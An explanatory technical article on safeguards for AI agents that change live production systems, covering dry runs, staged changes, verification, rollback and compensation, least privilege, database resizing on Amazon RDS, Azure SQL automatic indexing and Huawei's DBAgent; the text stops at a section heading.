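# AI agents that change production infrastructure: guarded actions, backup, verification and rollback

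## What an infrastructure agent changes, and the safeguards around it

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that changes the computer systems behind a live service. It may enlarge a database, restart a program that has stopped responding, move users' traffic from one group of servers to another, or restore an earlier version of software. Engineers have long done these jobs by hand or with scripts, and many still do. The jobs are part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services available, including responding to incidents.

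These agents work in production, the live systems and data that real users depend on, rather than in the test or staging copies where engineers rehearse changes. A mistake in production may stop customers from paying or destroy records that exist nowhere else, while the same mistake in a test copy only wastes a few hours. Most incidents at Google start with a change, either a new software version or a new configuration, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on introducing software gradually.

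### How software changes a live system

People who rent computers from a cloud company manage them remotely by sending requests to a control plane, the interface through which people and programs create, change or delete infrastructure. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes it from the data plane, which does a service's everyday work. For example, creating a storage area uses the control plane, while reading a file in that area uses the data plane. In *On building scalable control planes*, the AWS engineer van der Merwe (2026) compares the control plane to a thermostat because it holds a record of what should exist, measures what does exist, and keeps correcting the difference.

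A short request can therefore set off a lot of work. To launch one virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer), the control plane finds a host with room, connects network and storage, and issues credentials. A request to delete a database is just as short. Van der Merwe recalls that his team talked constantly about making sure that running machines would keep running if the control plane failed. That helps when the control plane breaks down, but not when a healthy control plane carries out a mistaken deletion.

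Scripts can also drive a control plane, but they typically follow a fixed rule, such as adding 100 gigabytes when a disk is 90 per cent full. An engineer chooses the condition, action and amount in advance and can test them. An agent built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can produce commands as well as prose) starts from something less specific, such as a complaint that checkout is slow. It reads measurements and logs, infers a likely cause, and then chooses an action and its parameters, such as the database, the setting and the new value. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the system acts towards the goal over time and adapts to results.

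That flexibility is the reason to use an agent at all, since nobody can script a repair for a fault they didn't foresee. It also makes testing less reassuring. In *AI in SRE*, a short article on Google's practice, Malesevic and Heiser note that such systems are "not always deterministic", so the same alert may lead to different actions on different days. They would keep conventional automation where it already works. In a longer white paper, also titled *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues add that an agent's speed and scale can spread a failure further and faster than a human operator would.

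Operators respond with guardrails, which are limits that software outside the model enforces, such as permissions, caps or required checks.

### From request to commit

The safeguards usually follow this order: request, precondition check, backup, dry run, staged change, verification, and then commit or rollback. Real systems omit some of these steps. To see what each step contributes, suppose an online shop runs its checkout on 40 servers, each limited to 50 connections to a shared database. Checkout has become slow, and an agent concludes that the servers have too few connections and that the limit should be raised to 80 per server.

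The agent must choose its operation from an action catalogue, which lists the operations it may request and the allowed range of each parameter. If the catalogue permits limits between 10 and 100, a request for a limit of 8,000 fails immediately, as does a request to delete the database if deletion is not listed. The catalogue does not stop a request based on a wrong diagnosis if the operation and its values are permitted.

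Software then checks whether the conditions for the action hold. In examples from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the action must respond to an open incident, no conflicting change may be in progress, and there must be spare capacity. They note that taking a group of servers out of service may carry little risk on an ordinary day but a great deal during a regional peak. A precondition check can catch a routine action attempted at a bad time, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to list, and only as they stood when the check ran.

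The next safeguard is a backup of whatever the change could destroy. For a setting, a note of the old value is enough. For data, the backup is usually a snapshot, a copy of the stored data at one moment. A backup limits the loss from a mistake but does not prevent the mistake. It works only if the copy is complete, somebody can restore it, and the mistaken action cannot reach the copy as well.

A dry run is a request that reports what a change would do without making it. At the shop, it would list forty servers with the old and new limits for each. If the agent had picked the payroll system's servers by mistake, a person or program could catch the error by comparing the list with the intended target. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every interface that agents use to offer this mode. But a dry run that shows the limit changing from 50 to 80 doesn't predict how the database will behave under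 the extra load.

Operators need staged changes, which they apply first to a small part of a system and extend only if that part stays healthy. Engineers also call this canarying. In Google's example, a new version fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives but gets only 5 per cent of traffic. The overall failure rate is then 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in a full release. Limiting the traffic protects users but also makes the fault harder to notice, because 1 per cent may disappear among everyday errors. Google's remedy is to measure the changed part separately and compare it with the rest.

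At the shop, 5 per cent means two servers. Suppose the database accepts 2,500 connections. Before the change, the forty servers could open 40 × 50 = 2,000. Changing two servers raises the total to 2,060, and everything looks healthy. Each further server adds 30, and the seventeenth server changed brings the total to 2,510, more than the database accepts. Staging a change catches faults that appear in the small part changed first, but it can miss those that build up in something the changed and unchanged parts share. Google lists shared data stores and networks among the reasons canary results may be misleading. Some changes cannot be staged at all, such as a change to a database that runs on a single server.

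Verification means measuring after a change whether it achieved its purpose and harmed nothing else. The control plane may report success as soon as the new limit is in force, even if checkout is still slow, and verification catches this kind of failure. It misses harm to anything that isn't measured and harm that appears later, such as at the evening peak. If no part of the system was left unchanged for comparison, operators have to compare measurements from before and after the change. Google calls this risky because measurements shift over time anyway. For example, checkout may have recovered because the lunchtime rush ended.

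If the measurements are good, the system commits, meaning it keeps the change and closes the operation. If they are bad, it rolls back, returning to the earlier configuration or version. A rollback removes a fault in the change itself but does not undo the effects the fault has already had. Both terms come from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave no effect, and whose abandoned work is never visible to other transactions. Changes to production seldom have that last guarantee, since real customers are using the two servers while they run with the new limit.

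### Backup, rollback and compensating action

"Undo" can mean several different repairs, and the wrong one may not fix the damage. Suppose an agent deletes the table that holds a shop's orders. Going back to last week's software does not restore the rows; only a backup can. If the shop has only a nightly snapshot, it loses every order placed since that snapshot. Point-in-time recovery can reduce this loss by restoring the data to a chosen moment from a snapshot and a log of later writes. If the snapshot dates from 02:00 and the deletion from 14:10, the database can replay the log up to 14:09. Gray already described this principle of rebuilding the system's state from an old state plus the log.

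Restoring a database can also erase good data. Customers may have changed their addresses at 14:30, in an undamaged table. If an operator restores the whole database over the live one, those changes are lost. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers, warns that returning to the original state can overwrite what other programs have written in the meantime.

A wrong setting calls for rollback, which returns a system to an earlier configuration or version but does not necessarily restore lost data. For example, if someone changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 3 and payments begin to fail, setting it back to 30 lets the next payments through but does not recover the ones that failed in between. The earlier version is also not always safe to return to. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when many changes follow one another closely, going back to the last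 good version may remove a security fix added since.

Restoring a copy or an earlier version cannot reverse every effect. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovery from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly gives the example of an email that its recipient has already read. Gray called actions that no system can undo "real", and gave the cash dispenser as an example. The remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect. For example, a second email corrects the price in the first, or the shop pays a refund. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that, unlike restoring a copy, compensation offsets an action according to what the action meant and leaves alone the work that others have since built on it. The result may differ from the state that the system would have reached had the action never happened.

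Compensation can also fail. Microsoft recommends recording how to undo each step and writing the undo steps so that running one twice does no extra harm. Irreversible steps should run only after all critical checks have succeeded.

The agent that caused the damage may be a poor choice to repair it. If it deleted the wrong thing because its picture of the system was wrong, it starts the recovery with the same picture. Vanlightly therefore argues that separate systems or people may have to handle recovery.

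### Permissions and instructions

The blast radius of a change is everything the change can harm if it goes wrong. Engineers shrink it by dividing systems into parts that fail separately. For example, van der Merwe recalls that AWS split its regions into zones, each with its own control plane and databases. An agent may mistakenly request something other than the intended change, so it is safer to estimate the blast radius as everything the agent's credentials allow it to affect. Credentials are the digital keys sent with a request to identify the sender to the control plane.

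This is the reason for the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that an agent should have an identity separate from any human user's and receive access only on demand. An agent that uses an engineer's credentials can do whatever that engineer can, including things unrelated to the task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published with international partners in May, advises organisations to enforce strict privilege controls and confine agents to low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it also calls for human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as in system resets or the deletion of critical records.

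Operators can also write a rule into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, such as "never delete a production database." This can make bad requests rarer. The model processes the rule together with the logs, error messages and everything else in its input to produce the next command, which may well comply but isn't guaranteed to. A guardrail such as a missing permission limits what a bad request can do, because the control plane enforces it outside the model. When a deletion request arrives, the control plane looks up the credentials, finds no right to delete, and refuses, regardless of the model's reasoning or any log entry that misled it.

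An approval rule can also be either an instruction or a guardrail. "Ask before deleting anything" is an instruction if it is only written in the prompt, and a guardrail if software blocks every deletion until a person confirms it. Systems differ in how much an agent may do without this confirmation.

Instructions are still somewhat useful because permissions are coarse. Permission to delete databases may cover both an abandoned test database and the live one beside it, and no permission can express "unless somebody still needs it". Guardrails also have gaps. A narrow credential protects very little if the agent can read a file that contains a broader one.

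Operators have to decide in advance whether to refuse or allow an agent's action when the check that should approve it is unavailable. Refusing the action is called failing closed, and allowing it is called failing open. Failing closed can delay recovery from a large outage, because the checking service may go down with everything else, and an agent that could have restarted the right program must then wait for a person. Some operators might reasonably accept the risk of allowing restarts without the check. The case for refusing is much stronger for deletions, since delaying a deletion usually does little harm and a mistaken one may be permanent.

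## Resizing a database, step by step

Making a database bigger can mean adding storage, the disk space that holds its data, or using a larger machine, with more processors or memory. Amazon Relational Database Service (RDS), which runs databases for AWS customers, has a separate setting for each. Customers can add storage while the database keeps running, but they can't reduce it in place. They can make the machine larger or smaller, but each change interrupts the service.

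### Enlarging the storage

A person or program enlarges the disk by sending the control plane a new size in gibibytes (GiB, each slightly more than a gigabyte). The new size must be at least 10 per cent larger than the current one, according to AWS's *Scaling up DB instance storage*. According to AWS's *Settings for DB instances*, the change causes no downtime but may slow the database until the change finishes, and customers can make at most four storage changes in any 24 hours.

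After the disk has grown, RDS runs a background phase that AWS calls storage optimization, and it rejects further storage changes until this phase ends. Until July 2026, customers also had to wait at least six hours between changes. *Amazon RDS Storage Can Now Be Modified Up to 4 Times* (2026), published by the Japanese company Classmethod the day after AWS removed that wait, describes a test of the new rule. The tester enlarged a 20 GB disk to 22, 25, 28 and then 31 GB, and optimization took between 10 and 20 minutes each time. RDS rejected the fifth increase with a message to try again in about 22 hours. The test disk was very small, and AWS warns that optimization can take several hours, so an agent that has just enlarged a disk can't count on enlarging it again soon.

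Before the first increase, the tester queried RDS for the sizes it would accept, which ranged from 22 to 65,536 GB. This query works as a partial dry run because it shows whether a size is valid. An agent should send the same query instead of relying on its model's training, because a model trained before July 2026 would have learned the six-hour rule. Reading the manual may not be enough either, because AWS's resize procedure contains a warning of an immediate outage for storage changes, while the newer settings table lists no downtime.

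RDS applies a database modification immediately only if the command includes an option to do so. Otherwise, as AWS's *Modifying settings for General Purpose SSD (gp3) storage* explains, RDS holds the change until the next maintenance window, a period the customer has set aside for such work. If an agent leaves the option out, RDS accepts the request but the disk stays the same size, perhaps for days. The agent therefore has to verify the change by checking the disk's actual size.

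Nobody can cancel a storage change once it has started. To undo it, according to AWS, an operator has to restore a backup into a new database with the original storage. Waiting until the disk is full is a bad idea, because AWS restricts other modifications to a database that has run out of space.

### Changing the machine

To resize a database that runs on a single machine, RDS first prepares a new machine of the requested size, which AWS calls the instance class. It then shuts down the database, detaches the storage from the old machine, attaches it to the new one and restarts the database. The database must then bring its data into a consistent state before it can accept work. According to AWS's *What factors affect my downtime or database performance in Amazon RDS?*, the length of the outage depends on how long this recovery takes.

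Customers can pay for a standby, a second machine in another zone with its own copy of the data. With a standby, RDS resizes that machine first. It then performs a failover, making the standby the main database and redirecting the database's network address to it. Finally, RDS resizes the original main machine, which is now the standby. Failovers typically take 60 to 120 seconds, but large unfinished transactions can make them longer.

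Resizing the standby first shortens the interruption, but it gives little warning if the new machine is too small, because the standby doesn't serve customers until the failover. If the machine can't handle the load, the operator can request the old size again. The data stays intact, but users face a second interruption.

### Trying the change on a copy

An operator who wants to test the new machine size before users depend on it can use a blue/green deployment. Blue is the live database, and green is a copy that RDS keeps up to date with it. The operator changes the machine size on green, tests it, and then switches users over. According to AWS's *Overview of Amazon RDS Blue/Green Deployments*, the downtime is usually under a minute. The method is available for MariaDB, MySQL and PostgreSQL.

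Before the switch, RDS checks that green is receiving blue's changes properly and has nearly caught up, and that no long-running writes are under way. AWS's *Switching a blue/green deployment in Amazon RDS* calls these checks guardrails, and RDS blocks the switch if any fail. RDS then stops new writes, drops all connections, waits for green to catch up, and swaps the databases' names so that the shop's software finds green at blue's old address. If the switch takes longer than a set limit, five minutes by default, RDS rolls it back.

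None of these checks shows that the green machine is large enough. A test on green can help, but AWS recommends keeping green read-only because writes made there can conflict with those arriving from blue. A team can therefore test the day's searches on green but not the day's orders. It also has to wait before measuring speed. AWS's *Creating a blue/green deployment in Amazon RDS* explains that green starts from a snapshot and fetches much of its data from slower storage only when a request needs it, so a test in the first minutes may mostly measure this loading.

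Automatic rollback works only until the switch is complete. After that, AWS keeps the old database read-only but stops copying changes to it. If an operator sends customers back to it an hour after the switch, that hour's orders will be missing unless somebody copies them across first.

Blue/green deployments are also the main way to reduce storage on RDS. The customer creates a green copy with a smaller disk and switches to it. AWS calculates the smallest allowed disk as follows:

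minimum size = current disk size × share in use × 1.2

A 1,000 GiB disk that is 30 per cent full could therefore shrink to 1,000 × 0.30 × 1.2 = 360 GiB. The formula may give a size that is slightly too small. BeeHero's *Reducing Amazon RDS Instance Size with Blue/Green Deployments*, a customer's account of the procedure, advises about 8.2 TB for a 10 TB disk with 6.5 TB in use, where the formula gives 7.8 TB. If the requested size is too small, the procedure finishes without a warning and green keeps the old size. An agent that took completion as success would then switch the shop to a new database without saving anything.

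Cloud SQL, Google Cloud's managed database service, can shrink a disk in place. As a dry run, an operator can query the smallest safe size and the estimated duration. Google Cloud recommends leaving spare room of about 100 GB or 20 per cent of current use, whichever is larger. The estimated duration is 20 minutes in an example from Google Cloud and 124 minutes in one from the user instructions of Nais, an application platform. Nais tells users to stop the application, make a backup by hand, and expect at least two hours of downtime.

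### Storage autoscaling, a resize without a language model

RDS can also enlarge a disk by itself if the customer turns on storage autoscaling and sets a maximum size. Autoscaling follows a fixed rule, described in AWS's *Managing capacity automatically with Amazon RDS storage autoscaling*. RDS enlarges the disk when free space has stayed at or below 10 per cent of the disk for at least five minutes. It adds 10 GiB, 10 per cent of the current disk, or the growth it predicts for the next seven hours from the past hour's measurements, whichever is largest. The published rule predates the July change and also includes the six-hour wait.

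In this guarded action, the rule can only enlarge the disk, up to a limit that a person chose. The same measurements always produce the same decision, so the customer can predict what the rule will do. In 2016, Google Cloud's *Digging in on Cloud SQL automatic storage increases* presented a comparable rule in which the threshold and the added amount both depend on the disk's current size.

The rule can still be too slow. After a large data load, the disk may fill up again before RDS can make another change, and AWS warns that the database may then stay full for several hours, which can harm it. The rule also doesn't identify the cause of the growth. An agent might, by reading logs or finding the table that has grown, and this is a better reason to use one than the resize itself.

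### A specification for the agent

An agent could use the following specification to choose between the two changes. The 10 per cent trigger and the five-minute condition come from RDS's autoscaling rule. The other thresholds are illustrative, and each operator would have to set its own.

| | Enlarge the storage | Change the machine size |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed parameters | Name of one listed database; new size in GiB; apply immediately | Name of one listed database; next size up or down from a fixed list |
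| Caps | 20% per change; 1,000 GiB in total; one change in 72 hours | One change in 7 days, not counting a rollback |
| Preconditions | At most 10% free for 5 minutes; less than 24 hours of space left; no other change in progress; size valid according to RDS | Healthy standby; no long transactions; for a reduction, the busiest hour of the past 14 days would use at most 70% of the new machine's processors |
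| Snapshot | Recent copy that the agent cannot delete | The same, plus a record of the old machine size |
| Replica first | Not possible, since RDS enlarges the live disk | Standby first; for a reduction, a green copy first |
| Failover | None | At a quiet hour, unless the database is already overloaded |
| Verification | Actual size within 30 minutes; errors and response times for 1 hour; growth for 6 hours | Errors, response times, processor and memory use through the next daily peak, and for at least 24 hours |
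| Rollback condition | None, because the disk cannot shrink in place | Response times above twice those of the same hour last week for 5 minutes: return to the old size |
| Escalation to a person | Second request within 72 hours, or less than 2 hours of space left after the change | Any rollback, or a failover longer than 5 minutes |

RDS doesn't enforce most of this table. Both changes use the same control-plane operation, ModifyDBInstance, as do dozens of others in AWS's settings table. A program can also use it to turn off deletion protection, disable automatic backups by setting their retention to zero days, or change the main password. Credentials that allow a resize also allow all of these changes unless the operator attaches further conditions.

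The operator therefore needs a small program between the agent and RDS. The agent sends it the name of a database, an action and a value. The program checks them against the table and sends the request to RDS with credentials that the agent never sees. It should offer no way to delete anything. Classmethod ended its test with one command that deleted the database, skipped the final snapshot and removed the automatic backups. That was sensible for a test, but running the same command on a live database could leave nothing to restore.

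The program should also refuse to move the database to a smaller machine when monitoring data is unavailable, because nobody can tell whether that machine will handle the load. An operator might reasonably still allow a single storage increase within the cap, because a full disk may stop the shop from taking orders, while an unnecessary increase only raises the bill.

### A disk that keeps filling

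This example is invented. The online shop's database has a 500 GiB disk that is 92 per cent full, which leaves 40 GiB. The data grows by 6 GiB an hour, so the space will last 40 ÷ 6 = 6.7 hours. The agent requests 600 GiB, the most that the 20 per cent cap allows. Free space rises to 140 GiB, enough for 140 ÷ 6 = 23.3 hours.

RDS shows the new size, the shop responds normally, and the disk is now only 77 per cent full. The resize has succeeded, but disk use is still growing by 6 GiB an hour. One possible cause is a stalled green copy of the database. AWS explains that in some PostgreSQL deployments, the live database keeps its log of recent writes until the green copy has replayed them. If the copy stops working, the log builds up on the live disk. An engineer can fix this by repairing or removing the copy, while a larger disk only delays the problem.

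Suppose the specification had no limit on repeated requests, and the agent could add 20 per cent whenever the disk reached 92 per cent. The second increase would come about 15 hours after the first, and the third about 18 hours after the second. RDS's limit of four changes a day would never stop it. After 34 hours the disk would have grown from 500 to 864 GiB, and the agent would have recorded three successful repairs. Even after an engineer found the cause, the shop would keep paying for the extra space until somebody shrank the disk with a blue/green deployment.

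A repeated request should therefore go to a person. The agent should also report the growth when it first increases the disk size, which gives an engineer 23 hours to find the cause. By the second request, the 600 GiB disk is 92 per cent full, and the remaining 48 GiB will last only eight hours.

Storage autoscaling would have started slightly earlier, when 50 GiB remained, and added 50 GiB. It could have added more about seven hours later. With a maximum of 1,000 GiB, the disk would have been full after at most 92 hours. The customer might not have noticed for much of that time. AWS sends a notification when the disk approaches its maximum, but CloudTrail, the AWS service that records requests to the control plane, doesn't log autoscaling operations.

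The example also shows why the specification uses the number of hours of space left. If the data grew by only 0.1 GiB an hour, the same 40 GiB would last 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. The disk would be just as full, but an engineer could deal with it the following week.

### A smaller machine that fails at the daily peak

In a second invented example, the shop's database runs on a machine with eight processor cores. It needs two cores at night and 5.5 at lunchtime. An agent tasked with saving money looks at the night's figures and, at 02:00, moves the database to a machine with four cores. During the 30-minute verification period that the operator has set, processor use is 50 per cent, up from 25, response times are normal, and there are no errors, so the agent commits the change.

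At 12:30 the database receives 5.5 cores' worth of work and can do only four, so 1.5 core-seconds of work join the queue each second. After ten minutes the backlog is 600 × 1.5 = 900 core-seconds, which would take the four cores 225 seconds to clear even if no new requests arrived. Customers now wait almost four minutes for a page, and most will have given up well before it loads.

Choosing 02:00 was reasonable in that AWS recommends switching databases when traffic is lowest, so that the interruption affects as few people as possible. But light traffic doesn't test whether the new machine is large enough for peak load. The change can still be made at night as long as verification continues through the next daily peak. A shop that is busiest on Saturdays may need up to a week of verification, and a payroll system may need it until the end of the month.

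Longer verification has two drawbacks. The operator should avoid other changes to the same database until it ends, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a slowdown. It also detects an undersized machine only after customers have used it at peak load. The precondition in the specification would have prevented this failure. The busiest hour needs 5.5 cores, but only four are available, so demand is 138 per cent of capacity, far above the 70 per cent limit. To stay within that limit, the shop needs 5.5 ÷ 0.7 = 7.9 cores, so the original machine was about the right size.

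Past processor use doesn't always show whether a smaller machine will be fast enough, though. A smaller machine often has less memory too, so the database can keep less of its data in memory and has to read more from disk. Measurements from the old machine don't show how much this will slow the database down, so the operator still needs to watch the first peak in load after the resize.

A storage increase needs a different monitoring period. The agent can confirm the new size in a few minutes, at almost any time of day. It needs several hours to measure growth, because a nightly import may fill the disk quickly and then stop. If the agent measured only during the import, it would report temporary growth as an emergency.

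### Restoring the snapshot or reverting the machine

At 12:30 the operator of the overloaded shop can restore the database from either of two snapshots. The more recent one was taken at 11:50, 40 minutes earlier. If the shop takes 30 orders a minute, restoring that snapshot loses 40 × 30 = 1,200 orders, including ones customers have already paid for. Restoring the other snapshot, taken just before the resize, loses everything since 02:00.

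Restoring the database would not fix the fault, because the data is undamaged and a restored database on four cores would be overloaded again. It might be even slower at first, because AWS warns of delays after a restore while the data loads from slower storage. Point-in-time recovery could reduce the loss to a few minutes of orders, but the machine would still have only four cores.

The right repair is to return to eight cores. RDS enlarges the standby and fails over to it, keeping all 1,200 orders. The failover causes a second interruption, typically one or two minutes long, during which up to 60 customers can't place an order and have to try again. It may last longer here because an overloaded database is likely to have unfinished transactions.

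That two-minute interruption is worth accepting at lunchtime if most orders are failing, but it makes more sense to wait until the evening if pages take only a tenth longer than usual. This is why the specification sets a threshold for rollback, so that the first sign of a slowdown doesn't trigger it.

The operator still needs the snapshot in case the data is damaged, so the specification requires both a snapshot and a record of the old machine size. Its rollback condition names the machine size so that the software doesn't restore the snapshot by default.

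### What database agents may do by themselves

Google's current database agents have less freedom than this specification would give them. *Introducing Database Operations Agents* (Shivprasad and Mehta, 2026) presents two. One, the Database Observability Agent, looks for the cause of a problem in measurements and logs and recommends a repair. For example, it may suggest that a Cloud SQL database reuse its connections, and give the reason and the expected effect. It can also carry out validated actions, such as adding an index (a structure that helps the database find rows quickly), but only after the user approves them. In August 2026, the ability to carry out these actions was still in preview with selected customers.

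The Database Onboarding Agent recommends a type of database for a new application and writes the commands to create it, which the user then runs. Shivprasad and Mehta don't list resizing a disk or machine among the actions that either agent carries out. Automation has gone further with index changes, which Azure SQL, Microsoft's database service, can make and reverse without approval for each one.

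RDS storage autoscaling also doesn't require approval for each increase. The customer approves the rule and its maximum once, and the worst the rule can do by itself is enlarge a disk unnecessarily. An operator could give an agent the same standing approval for one storage increase every 72 hours, with little more risk. Moving to a smaller machine is harder to approve in advance, because the damage may appear only at the next peak in load and the repair interrupts the service again.

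## Automatic indexing in Azure SQL and diagnosis at Huawei Cloud

Azure SQL Database was creating and dropping indexes on customers' live databases, without requiring customers to approve each change, years before today's language models existed. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic et al., 2019) describes the service, which had by then been generally available for more than two years. The service recommended indexes for every database in Azure SQL Database, applied the recommendations automatically for a large fraction of them, and made hundreds of thousands of databases significantly faster.

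### What an index changes

An index lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. Suppose the online shop's orders table has 50 million rows and a customer opens her order history. With an index on the customer number, the database can look up her number in a sorted structure and go straight to her twelve orders instead of reading all 50 million rows.

A table can have too many indexes as well as too few. Each index slows down writes, because the database has to add every new order to it as well as to the table. Indexes also take up disk space, and the disk in the resize example was already nearly full.

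Creating or dropping an ordinary index changes how long a query (a request to read or change data) takes, but not its result. The service can easily reverse the change by dropping an index it created or using a short definition to rebuild one it dropped. It needs no snapshot, because an index holds only copies of data already in the table.

Some indexes, however, also enforce a rule, such as that no two customers share an email address, and dropping one could let bad data in. Rebuilding an index on a very large table may take hours. If queries become so slow in the meantime that the shop's software times out, customers see a failure, even though the data is intact.

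### Choosing and building the index

Building every plausible index to see which ones help would overload a live database, so index tuners, the software that recommends indexes, work from estimates. Every query has a plan, the series of steps the database takes to answer it, and the query optimizer picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Index tuners typically give the optimizer a hypothetical index and get back the plan and estimated cost the query would have if the index existed (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*). This dry run predicts performance as well as describing the change, but the prediction depends on the accuracy of the optimizer's estimates. Das and colleagues found those estimates unreliable and concluded that the service had to detect and correct slowdowns quickly.

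*Anytime Algorithm of Database Tuning Advisor for Microsoft SQL Server* (2020) describes the method behind a tuner that was then in private preview for Azure SQL. The tuner takes a workload (a set of queries and writes) and limits on total storage, tuning time, indexes per table and columns per index. These limits serve the same purpose as the caps in an action catalogue.

*Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (SQLPerformance, 2018) reports that the database's automatic indexing service considered a seven-day window when it looked for new indexes. It dropped an index if it exactly duplicated another or if no query had used it for 90 days. The database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited tested the service by running 20 queries at once for a day against a database with almost no indexes (*Performance Tuning*, 2019). The service merged two suggested indexes into one, so later writes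 had one extra index to update instead of two.

SQLServerCentral's *Azure SQL Database* explains that the service postpones index changes if the database's resource use has passed 80 per cent in the last 20 minutes. It then builds the index online, so customers can keep using the table. Microsoft's *How online index operations work* explains that the new index receives new data during the build, but no query reads from it until it is complete. The build still needs a few short locks, which make other operations on the table wait.

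Brent Ozar Unlimited also found two precautions in the script that the service runs. The script sets its own deadlock priority to low, so if the index build and a customer's transaction are each waiting for the other, the database aborts the index build. Just before it starts the build, the script also checks that the customer still has automatic tuning switched on, because the customer might have turned it off while the job was waiting.

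### Measuring the effect

An index can't be tried on 5 per cent of traffic, because all queries on a table share its indexes, so the service relies on comparing measurements from before and after the change. In 2018, according to SQLPerformance, it used a 12-hour baseline and then compared the processor time of each query for up to three days. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance* gives a range of 30 minutes to 72 hours for this comparison, and Brent Ozar Unlimited adds that the longer periods are for queries that don't run often. The service reverts the change as soon as it detects a slowdown. It also reverts a change that brings no significant improvement, which makes sense because a useless index still slows down writes.

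Wu and colleagues, citing the 2019 paper, report that the service reverted around 11 per cent of the indexes it created because queries became slower. Each of those indexes stayed in a customer's live database until the service detected the slowdown. The figure excludes any slowdowns that the comparison missed, so the other 89 per cent may not all have helped.

The comparison is difficult partly because the workload can change for reasons unrelated to the index. Suppose the order-history query takes 40 milliseconds of processor time without an index and 4 with one, and normally runs 100,000 times a day. The index should cut the daily total from 4,000 seconds to 400. If a sale begins the same morning and brings twelve times as many visits, the total is 4,800 seconds, and the index appears to have made things worse. Comparing the time per run removes this error, but this comparison doesn't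 help if each run starts doing different work, for instance if the shop begins showing customers five years of orders instead of one.

Some queries don't run during the comparison. A tax report that runs once a year might depend on an index that nothing else uses. The service could drop that index after 90 days without use, find no slower queries in the following three days, and keep the change. Months later the report would run slowly, and the person running it might not connect the problem with the missing index.

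Slow queries can also escape notice because they take longer to appear in the statistics. Microsoft describes this problem in a related feature, automatic plan correction, which returns a query to an earlier plan when a new one performs worse. A query might finish 15 times within milliseconds while other runs take minutes or time out. The feature checks the fast runs and finds no regression before the slow ones appear in the statistics. To catch such cases, Microsoft offers an optional second check five minutes after the plan changes.

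### One query gains and another loses

Wu and colleagues measured how often an index that helps overall harms particular queries. They took 724 queries from 14 benchmark and real-world workloads, let a tuner recommend indexes for each query separately, and ran each query before and after. Total running time fell 47 per cent, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries became significantly slower. Results varied a lot between databases. In one real workload of 36 queries, none regressed and total running time fell by 88 per cent. In another, only four of 21 queries regressed, but the total rose by 17 per cent.

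Each of those indexes had been chosen for the query that it slowed down. The most common cause of the significant regressions was a nested-loop join, a plan that goes through the rows of one table and looks up matches for each row in a second table. Suppose the optimizer expects ten rows, and each lookup takes 0.05 milliseconds with the new index. The optimizer estimates that the join will take half a millisecond, so it drops the old plan, which read the second table once from start to finish. If there are really a million rows, the join takes 50 seconds, and the old plan may have been much faster.

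In a live database, a new index may harm a different operation from the one it was meant to help. Virtual-DBA, a database support company, investigated an index that Azure had created and then reverted. The affected operations were using 108.15 per cent more resources than before, while the whole workload was using only 3.89 per cent more. If nothing else had changed, those operations made up just 3.89 ÷ 108.15 = 3.6 per cent of the original workload, so someone checking only the total could easily have mistaken the increase for ordinary variation. The cause was bulk inserts, which add many rows at once and now had to update the new index too. Azure's reports didn't name the operation, so the engineers had to find it themselves.

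Reverting the index fixes the query it slowed down but removes the benefit for the queries it sped up. Wu and colleagues call reverting all the recommended indexes a "naive" response, and suggest telling the optimizer to ignore the index for the one query it harms. Only the database's owner knows which queries matter most, because processor time doesn't measure that. A shop, for example, would probably accept a nightly report that takes ten minutes longer if checkout became a tenth of a second faster.

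### What Azure SQL does now

Microsoft has become more cautious about making index changes the default. Visual Studio Magazine (2017) reported that Microsoft would switch on automatic tuning from 15 January 2018 for every server whose owner had not configured it. By July 2024, the defaults for new servers enabled plan correction but not index creation or index dropping. A March 2026 version of Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* still describes Azure SQL Database as creating the indexes a database needs and dropping unused ones, but a customer who wants this now has to give standing approval, as with storage autoscaling on RDS.

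When an engineer applies a recommendation with the Apply button in Azure's web portal, the service measures the result and can revert the change. If the engineer instead runs the same recommendation as a database command, the service does neither, so the engineer has to notice any slowdown.

### DBAgent at Huawei Cloud

Azure's service can fix a slow query only if an index or an older plan would fix it. The cause might instead be a transaction left open, a badly written query or a memory setting. *DBAgent* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, presents a language-model agent that diagnoses this wider range of faults in Huawei Cloud's Data Warehouse Service (DWS), a database service for analysing large amounts of data.

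The agent forms a hypothesis, calls a tool to test it, revises the hypothesis based on the result, and repeats. In one example, a user asks why a query is slow. The agent fetches system measurements and finds abnormal disk activity and too many temporary files. It then examines the query's plan, finds that the plan has got worse, searches a knowledge base for remedies, and recommends creating an index and pinning the query to a good plan.

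Its catalogue has one tool for searching the knowledge base; one for processor, memory, disk and network measurements; seven for the database's workload; and four for its structure and settings. A second model turns the raw output into short descriptions, such as a sudden rise in processor use at 10:35. This step loses a lot of information. Chen and colleagues score the detection of unusual measurements with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found. With 100 readings of up to ten metrics, F1 was 18 per cent. If every alarm had been right, the detector would have found about one anomaly in ten. Chen and colleagues tuned the detector to avoid false alarms and consider it good enough to locate suspicious periods in the two to three hours of data that the agent usually examines.

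### Training on frozen incidents

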